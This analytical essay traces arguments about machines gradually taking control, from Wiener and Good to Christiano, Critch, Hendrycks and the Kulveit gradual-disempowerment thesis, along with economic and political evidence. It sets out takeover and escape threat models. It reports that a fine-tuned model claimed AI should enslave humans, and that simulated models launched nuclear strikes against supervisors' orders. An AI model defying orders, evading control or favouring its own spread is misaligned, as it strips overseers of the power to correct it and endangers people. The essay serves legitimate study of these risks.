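Gonçalves's reading fits the Manchester talk well, since Turing spoke there of frightened intellectuals and borrowed from a satirical novel. It fits the May broadcast less well, because there Turing directed his warning at the whole species, telling a general audience that the danger "can give us anxiety". If Gonçalves is right, Turing expected machines to take control and rather looked forward to the effect on the people in charge. But that hope depended on who trained the machines, and large companies now train the most capable ones.

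### Wiener, Samuel and the time to react

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that people had dismissed Butler for a bad reason. They assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and inferred that humans could always change its course. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) replied that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, whereas newer ones did some of the thinking.

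His main evidence was a program that played draughts (checkers). It scored each possible move by a fixed list of features, such as the number of pieces gained. Between games it went over past results and changed how much each feature counted. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Turing's off switch works only if someone knows which moments are strategic. A driver heading for a wall may hit it despite having good brakes if he brakes too late. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about the body's position, so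 the patient falls over.

Wiener applied the same reasoning to processes much slower than a person. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in someone's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading. He didn't connect this with Butler, but it fits gradual disempowerment better than the speeding car does. A civil servant might automate one office well and retire before anyone could see what automating all the offices had done.

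Wiener also offered something to fill the gap Turing left. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He supposed that the clever Greek slave of a dull Roman must often have ended up directing his master. This is conjecture, since Wiener gives no actual example, but it describes how a clever slave could gain control without a revolt if his master kept taking his good advice.

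The press put this more crudely. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a newspaper headline about Wiener, "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener himself blamed people, and in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men* he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. In his view, believing otherwise meant believing in magic or believing that human will is an illusion too. Many people agreed, including Burck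 (1964), who told *Fortune* readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a computer's conclusions were the logical consequences of its data and program.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines will rebel because they want to, but it doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory. The factory does exactly what its owner intended, and ruins him because he can't react in time. Wiener could therefore be right about control even if Samuel is right that no machine wants anything.

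Neither man changed his view much. In draft comments on an older and calmer article by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel also thought that computers would be displacing many more office workers than factory workers if a growing economy did not keep demanding more data processing. Twenty good years are fair evidence against a quick disaster, but little evidence against a slow loss of influence, which could include many good years.

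Learning systems have since weakened Samuel's reply. His own program was an early sign of this, because he chose the features but the program set their weights by playing. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good remarked that the cliché about computers doing only what they are programmed to do had "begun to wear thin". In today's language models, even the features come from training. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and then train it further on examples or feedback. They don't write the rules by which the finished model answers a question.

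*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, shows how far the result can depart from anyone's intentions. They trained a language model to write code with hidden security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes contained malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans, though the training examples contained no such view. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Even if everything in the model came from its data and training, it doesn't follow that the model has only its trainers' intentions, just as a child taught at school doesn't have only the teacher's intentions.

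Samuel's reply still holds as a point about responsibility. He complained in 1981 that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer "for man's failings". People choose to train these systems and put them to work, so they remain responsible for the failings even when the systems behave in ways they did not expect.

### From accumulation to explosion

Good's essay also changed what many later writers worried about. He proposed building a machine that could learn as a baby does, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. In a 1965 paper he named this the "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

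Butler's machines improve only as fast as people improve them. In Good's account, the improved machine makes the next improvement, so the pace no longer depends on how quickly people invent. This draws attention to a single machine and a short period. If an intelligence explosion is coming, whether the first machine is docile matters far more than whether a town still has clerks who know the rates. Work on AI catastrophe, including the warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has largely followed Good.

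The argument assumes that machine intelligence has no low ceiling and that each round of redesign is about as easy as the last. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which shows how little evidence he had about timing, but a guess that was too early doesn't disprove the mechanism.

Good's 1962 essay also describes, almost as a joke, a slow route to subordination. The machines would create problems such as unemployment, and would then have to suggest political and economic solutions. People would accept the suggestions if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". This could happen in a single ministry, without an intelligence explosion and with machines far less able than the ones Good imagined.

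### Drifting into dependence

The political theorist Langdon Winner returned to the slow version in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He studied why so many writers had felt that technology was out of control when people make it and use it. Part of his answer was drift, in which many technologies, each introduced for narrow reasons, interact in ways nobody planned, so a society can end up somewhere no one chose. Another part was what he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. Garrett had seen an example on his road in New Jersey, where a salesman was persuading farmers to buy self-playing pianos on credit because a factory had to keep running.

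Later critics have objected that talk of autonomous technology makes the outcome look more inevitable than it is. Winner did propose a remedy, "epistemological Luddism," in which people deliberately disconnect or take apart some systems for a time to find out what they depend on. A hospital, for example, could run one ward on paper for a week and see what went wrong. Such experiments would cause some inconvenience, but they would give at least a partial answer to the Erewhonian philosopher's question of how many machines his country could do without.

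The roboticist Hans Moravec described how machines could gain power legally, through companies. In *Robot* (1999) he expected competition to push people out of companies altogether, including from management. Firms run by robots would then compete for matter, energy and space. Unlike Butler's engines, these firms would have their own money, and in a completely free market they would bid up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec, who welcomed robots as humanity's descendants, thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the firms to support everyone and requiring them to obey laws made for human benefit. His forecast therefore depends on people still controlling the state after they have left the economy, and he didn't show that they would.

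A compact statement of the whole argument reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It suggests that people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. This would happen without people choosing to hand over power or machines seizing it. People would let machines decide more because the results were better. In time the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

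Joy learned only when he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Joy called the crimes murderous but still saw some merit in the reasoning, which can be judged apart from its author. Much of it was already in earlier work. Garrett had said that people would not dare to destroy the machine, and Forster had described a system too complex for anyone to understand. The passage adds that people could be right, at the time, to hand over each decision because the machine really does decide better, so they need not be lazy or deceived to do it.

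The passage doesn't show that people would fail to keep a way of doing things without the machines. Airlines already train pilots to fly by hand, although autopilots do most of the flying, and a society could pay for similar practice in other fields. The argument also doesn't support Kaczynski's conclusion that people should destroy industrial society, because if turning off the machines amounts to suicide, so does destroying them.

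Joy soon moved on from the slow danger. Most of his essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots that copy themselves, where one accident or one malicious person might cause a catastrophe, and he asked scientists to give up some lines of research. He also told his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, that he worried about people merging with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. The philosopher's opponents in *Erewhon* had found comfort in the same thought, and Forster's characters also got used to things such as smelly bathwater.

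## Why would people keep handing work and decisions to machines?

In the passage Joy quoted, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Competition is another reason, and it affects even people who would rather keep the decisions. For example, ten companies might sell car insurance in one country, all with clerks who read every claim. One company lets software settle small claims, so it pays out in minutes and cuts its costs by a tenth. It lowers its prices and starts to draw customers from the other nine. A manager at a rival company may believe that clerks treat people more fairly, but if she keeps them she has to charge more or earn less, so she buys the software too. Once all ten companies have it, none has an advantage, but any company that went back to clerks on its own would lose customers.

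People, firms and states face *competitive pressure* to delegate to machines when they would lose out by delegating less than their rivals. A firm would lose sales. A public agency rarely has rivals, but it has a budget and a queue, and officials who read appeals unaided will fall behind if applicants use software to write long ones. An army may lose a battle if its drones have to wait for an officer's approval, because the enemy can shoot them down in the meantime. Each has a good reason to delegate, whether or not it wants humanity to end up subordinate to machines.

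The pressure to delegate exists only if delegating is profitable. If the insurance software kept paying fraudulent claims, the companies with clerks would win their customers back. Human checks catch such mistakes, but they take time. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to check machines carefully at first and to drop the checks after months or years without a correction. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind their competitors, perhaps until they can't compete at all. A supervisor who vetoes every proposal she doesn't understand rejects good ones too, and her firm loses more from this as the machines improve.

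Kulveit and colleagues name two other things that add to the pressure. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules, social contributions and income tax, but AI systems carry few such costs, so a firm might save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no better. Firms and students also have less reason to invest in a skill they expect machines to take over, so fewer people can do the work well by the time a machine is ready. A legislature could change the difference in tax.

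### Results that nobody chose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers hand more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. In another, play and leisure disappear because those who spend time on them lose to those who only work. The technology is remote, but a freelance translator who takes August off already risks losing some work to one who doesn't. Bostrom distinguished what competition rewards from what people enjoy, and thought that under some conditions only a global policy could bring them back into line.

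In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version that needs much less exotic technology. Machine learning tries a huge number of options and keeps those that score well, so it works best on goals that people can measure easily and quickly. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. A police force that used such methods to reduce complaints might eventually hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. People would correct the measures for a while, but Christiano expects this job to become too complex for them, so they would need machines for it too.

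The machines in Christiano's scenario are obedient, but their owners have given them bad targets. He also expects people to get richer for a while, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. But bad targets are an old problem, as when teachers teach to a test, and people could use the same machines to find better ones. His scenario depends on machines getting better at gaming the targets faster than they help people improve them.

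In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch asks why such a process would be hard to stop. He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster that way, and they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. They retire nearly all their human workers on generous terms. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that consumers are being harmed.

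Critch then retells the story twice. In one version the engineers lose their jobs before the managers, and in the other the banks automate themselves, whereas in the original the companies stopped using banks. The outcome hardly changes. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front. If one AI company shut down or made its systems perfectly safe, its rivals would take over its customers and the pressure would remain. Critch therefore wants people to reduce that pressure as well as improve particular machines.

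Critch's stories end in human extinction, after the companies use up resources such as farmland and drinking water. Competition alone isn't enough to produce that ending. In one version, governments also can't shut the companies down without a civil war, which Critch assumes more than he argues for. The earlier steps are more plausible because they require only that managers keep doing what they already do.

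### How fast a small advantage works

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose machine-run firms have 1% of a market and human-run firms have 99%, so the odds are 1 to 99. If the machine-run firms grow faster by *s* a year, then after *t* years those odds have multiplied by *e* to the power *st*, where *e* is about 2.718:

odds after *t* years = (1/99) × *e*^(*st*)

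The two groups are level when *e*^(*st*) reaches 99, which takes about 4.6/*s* years.

| Extra growth per year (*s*) | Share after 20 years | Share after 100 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 7% | 230 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 60% | 92 |
| 20% | 36% | over 99% | 23 |

An advantage of 2% a year would therefore take longer to transform a market than most countries have existed, while one of 20% would do so within a single career. Only the product of *s* and *t* matters, so ten years at 20% give the same 7% share as a century at 2%.

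The formula uses only the difference between the two growth rates, so human-run firms could keep growing while machine-run firms took almost the whole market. If human-run firms grew by 1% a year, they would be nearly three times as large after a century, and their owners might never see a year of decline.

These values of *s* are illustrations, and a real advantage would change over time. It would grow if the machines kept improving, and it would be negative in trades where customers insisted on a human. The formula also leaves out human-run firms that become machine-run, as the insurance companies did, which could make the change much faster. Market share doesn't measure influence directly, because a machine-run firm might still have human owners who can tell it what to do.

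### Is this natural selection?

Biologists use the same formula for the spread of an advantageous gene in a simple population, where *s* is the strength of selection. Hendrycks argues that the process is the same too. He applies a test from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from the designs and data of old ones, and users adopt some far more than others.

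Hendrycks also argues that selection tends to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better. Owners will also switch off a system that is easy to remove sooner than one their daily operations rely on. The second example is persuasive because the machine doesn't need to be cunning. Offices already keep bad payroll software for years because replacing it is so much trouble.

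Machines can inherit traits in ways that animals can't. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing versions of a model from cases in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent gained at the forge, but a developer can pass on a model's learned improvements to its successor. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that AI systems don form separate family lines, because companies copy ideas from their rivals, and that engineers can make large changes on purpose instead of waiting for small accidental ones. For these reasons, they think natural selection is a poorer guide to AI.

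Their main objection is that people do the selecting. Boudry takes the evolutionary danger seriously, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. But breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by controlling which ones reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lines grow. If developers weed out deceitful systems, they are selecting against the traits Hendrycks fears.

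Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with breeding is less comforting than it looks. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection is open. Even a breeder can lose control, according to a figure from the paper shown in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on the farmers' control over breeding,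 but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape control.

Boudry answered that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports acting early, but it doesn't establish how close the danger is.

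Gradual disempowerment can happen whichever side is right, because it doesn't depend on machines being selfish. Hendrycks explains which AI systems spread, while the insurance example shows how a way of running a company spreads. If developers succeeded in breeding obedient AI, managers would have even more reason to delegate to it. Farmers controlled their horses' breeding, but a farmer who refused to use horses would still have struggled to compete with his neighbours.

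### Who sets the rules?

People can also change what competition rewards. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute this partly to regulation and partly to passengers who care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Laws could similarly discourage delegation to machines. A state could license only clinics where a doctor signs each diagnosis, make companies liable for decisions that no person reviewed, or tax machines as heavily as wages. Some buyers might also prefer human work. All of these reduce *s* in the formula. A rule that cut it from 20% to 2% would lengthen 23 years to 230.

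Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Buyers also put less pressure on companies to limit delegation than to make products safe. Passengers fear crashes, so they reward careful airlines, but a driver who chooses the cheapest insurance gets the whole benefit of the lower price and bears only a tiny part of any loss of human influence. Consumer preferences are therefore unlikely to limit delegation enough without laws.

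The usual reply is that states compete too. In Critch's scenario with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the production web. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract its companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or "fall behind in significance". Christiano also expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the process, but says the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

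This reply is strong for some kinds of work and weak for others. A country that insists on human judges and nurses will pay for them in higher taxes, but foreign competitors can't take over its courts or hospital wards. Exporters and armies do face foreign competition. A large country can also make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there. Critch himself mentions research on "races to the top", in which competitors raise their standards, as well as on races to the bottom. Competition between states limits what a government can do alone, but still leaves it many options.

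Treaties could protect armies that hold back from using AI, if each side could check on the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. No comparable instrument exists for finding out what an AI system might do. The private companies that lead AI development also improve the technology so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finish negotiating it.

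### Is the pressure visible yet?

AI development is one example of competition favouring ability over human understanding. Hendrycks recalls that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Nobody set out to make AI opaque, but developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform far better and are much harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that opacity isn't new, since breeders selected crops for centuries without knowing about DNA. That is true, but developers still gave up a useful form of oversight because the alternative performed better.

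Delegation is easy to find in 2026. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that its researchers used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend their mathematical model, derive several results, search the literature and prepare drafts, which they then reviewed and edited. They may have felt pressure to keep up with other researchers, or just found the tools useful. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives that careful firms will lose ground. Testing this would require following similar firms for several years to see whether those that kept human review lost customers to those that dropped it.

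In the armed forces, the motive is more explicit: speed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and strike targets. An American strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster, and it is meant to include nuclear command and communications. The pressure argument predicts that armies will want this speed. But commanders still make the decisions, and wanting to be faster than an enemy doesn't show that a slower army would lose.

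Armies also have a strong reason to hold back, because they gain little from deciding faster if some of their decisions start wars that their governments didn't want. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders and military commanders in a simulation. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A simulation isn't a war, and today's models are considerably more capable, but the 2025 study found that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

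## What happens when economies and states no longer need people?

If competition leads firms, ministries and armies to replace most of their people, those people will lose their pay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they will also lose the influence that comes from being needed, which people have in addition to deliberate means such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. A king needed peasants to produce a harvest he could tax and to serve in his army, so he had reasons to keep them alive even if he cared nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

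Machines that do the work would end this dependence, even if they all obeyed their owners. A mining company with obedient robots has no reason to help pay for a school in the mining town. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended the argument in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

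Being needed doesn't guarantee people good treatment. Cotton planters in the American South needed the people they enslaved, and treated them brutally for generations. People gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to work, leave or fight back. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past societies did abhorrent things, and claim only that these societies still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. So their argument is mainly about losing a minimum that even cruel rulers had to respect.

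### The most a worker can charge

American consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and workers receive about 60% of US income, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Firms sell coffee, for example, because people want it and have wages to buy it.

Suppose a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for 20 dollars, as well as a person can. No employer then has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more than 20 dollars an hour. If the machine's cost falls by 20% a year, so does the most that a bookkeeper can charge. After five years it is:

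20 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 6.55 dollars

After ten years it is about 2.15 dollars, though the bookkeeper is as good at the job as ever. This calculation leaves out prices. If everything the bookkeeper bought also became 20% cheaper each year, 6.55 dollars would buy as much after five years as 20 dollars did at the start. Many services might become cheaper, but rent might not.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) builds such a ceiling into a model of the whole economy, where machines can eventually do any kind of work if they have enough compute (computing capacity), and compute grows without limit. A worker's wage in this model can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace that worker. But the ceiling stops falling above zero, because compute always has other valuable uses.

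Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before such machines existed. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked there in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If the machine economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

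The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce things. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone would have to bid for them against the machine economy. Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Duvenaud worries about this competition. He told Wiblin that people might live in luxury for a long time, until the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or power ran short and they had to compete with machines for it.

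Even if wages hold up, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero in Restrepo's model. The share can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

so once machines had 99 times as much compute as all human workers together, workers would receive at most 1% of income. Restrepo's figures suggest that this is some way off. They put the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and one human brain at somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much compute as the machines. If machine compute doubled every year, it would draw level in 13 to 23 years. Efficient software could shorten this a great deal, since a machine may not need as much compute as a brain to do the same job.

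### When wages hold up

In these models, wages hold up if people remain necessary for some tasks, or if machine capacity stays scarce. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the growth of capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) If automation is slow enough, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get, and machines can eventually do them all, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point, if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers for the remaining jobs.

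Kulveit and colleagues' chart of wages rising and then crashing is based on the case where machines can do everything. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that Korinek and Suh also present a case in which people keep their share of income, at least at first. The chart therefore shows what full automation would do to wages, but it isn't evidence that full automation will happen.

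Physical work might delay the point at which economies no longer need people. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines need far more compute for physical tasks than for mental ones. They take over the mental work after about eleven and a half years, while people keep the physical work, and a share of income with it, for decades longer. By year 100 that share has fallen to zero. It would stay above zero only if some physical work could never be automated or if compute stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that wages could rise for people who can check what machines have done, as long as such people are scarce.

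A fall in workers' share of income can even raise wages. The hourly wage is output per hour times workers' share of that output. If output per hour rises from $50 to $70 while the share falls from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $30 to $35. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share produced about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. But by this formula, workers whose share is zero earn nothing, so the result doesn't extend to full automation.

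People could also earn good wages and still lose their influence. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or delivering food, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live music. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, but it can grow without more supplementary work. In the model, machines can eventually supply all the bottleneck work, while people keep some of the supplementary work because it isn't worth using compute on. A miners' strike could once leave a country without power, which gave miners the kind of bargaining strength that Haldane noticed in the 1920s. A strike by musicians would cause much less disruption. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI.

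### Governments that live on oil

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks could apply a cruel rule leniently, but obedient machines would do neither. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a democratic government might feel forced to restrict protest, because if a third of the population had no jobs to go to, they could block the roads every day. The government would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work.

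No state has yet replaced its citizens with machines, but some governments get most of their revenue from oil and need little tax from their people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these "rentier states" should be less democratic than others. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). One explanation he examined was that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

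The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because an oil-rich monarchy might have been just as undemocratic without oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

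In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo had also found it reassuring that most resource-rich states eventually became more democratic, but Andersen and Ross showed that other states had democratised further and faster.

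This timing supports the argument about states, because oil began to harm democracy only once governments got the money. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, tested the link more directly, with better data on government revenue. Countries that got most of their revenue from sources other than tax were much less likely to be democratic. The evidence that taxation itself promotes democracy was more mixed. So the oil studies better support the idea that unearned money helps rulers resist their people than the idea that taxpayers win the vote by bargaining.

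Political scientists still disagree about how oil affects politics, and Brooks and Kurtz think in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that they may be further from a consensus than they were a decade earlier. Single cases are also hard to interpret. Guyana's democracy has weakened since ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, but Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that blaming the oil may obscure much older political tensions.

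Two other findings limit the comparison between oil and AI. According to studies that Prichard and colleagues review, oil helps dictatorships last but has little effect on countries that are already democratic. Norway, which was an established democracy when it discovered oil, has remained one. Oil also did democracy no measurable harm as long as private companies kept the profits. Profits from AI would also go to private companies first, so much would depend on how governments took their share.

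But the comparison with oil states could also understate the danger. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the police, the army and the ministries, and any of them might change sides. A government with automated police would be free of that check as well as of its need for taxpayers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that taxation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike and rebel, which rulers have had to take into account even where nobody could vote.

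### Culture without a human audience

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, which for them includes beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on. Recipes and trades spread because they helped the people who learned them, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines write, choose and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers.

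Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But Sydney still depended heavily on a human audience, because people shared the conversations out of fascination.

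Human culture might become marginal without shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. This part of their argument has the least evidence. As long as people are the audience, film and news producers have to hold their attention, even if machines do the writing. That gives people some influence, though addictive videos also hold attention and may do viewers no good.

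### How one loss leads to another

People normally use one institution to correct another. Voters get the state to regulate firms, and journalists expose the state's abuses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on each other can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking. An industry that no longer needed workers could do the same with much more money and no risk of strikes.

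They also argue that fixing a problem in one part of society can worsen problems in another. Suppose machines take most jobs, and voters respond by taxing automated firms and paying every adult a monthly income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. A ruling party could punish a troublesome region by cutting its payments. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help limit that power, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever had influenced the voters.

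These examples show that losses can spread, but not that they usually do. Kulveit and colleagues describe the connections between institutions as neutral toward human values, so improvements can spread through them too. A healthy state could break up a firm that had become too powerful, as states have done before. Their conclusion depends on the further claim that firms, governments and audiences would all have reasons to replace people at about the same time, leaving no institution healthy enough to repair the others.

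### People would still own the machines

Wiblin raised an objection with Duvenaud. If people own all the AI systems, the profits will go to people, making them richer and more powerful than ever. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen expects "plenty of human ownership" and many checks and balances, and sees no reason why AI systems would band together against humans.

Duvenaud answered Wiblin with two examples of owners who lost out. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but industrial wealth went mostly to other people. Kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems wouldn't need to band together, because competition would push owners to give them more and more freedom.

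The example of the aristocracy is weaker than it looks, because most aristocrats lost ground by owning farmland while others owned the factories. Someone with shares in AI companies is more like the factory owner. Kings are a better example. English kings gave up power largely because they needed money that Parliament could refuse them, and the owners of a machine economy might need the AI systems that manage it just as badly. But an obedient system would not bargain with its owner as Parliament did with the king. Duvenaud himself said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small income forever.

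Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could study, such as how often owners overrule their automated funds and firms, whether they understand the decisions they overrule, and how much money overruling costs them. If owners could intervene sensibly and at little cost, ownership would protect them. But most people own few shares, so a small group of owners could still tyrannize everyone else.

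### Honest machines would warn their owners

A machine that really served its owner would presumably tell her if she was losing control, and might suggest what to do about it. Critics of the argument doubt that people with such good advice could drift into a disaster that nobody wanted. This objection has some force against scenarios in which people fail to notice that they are losing control.

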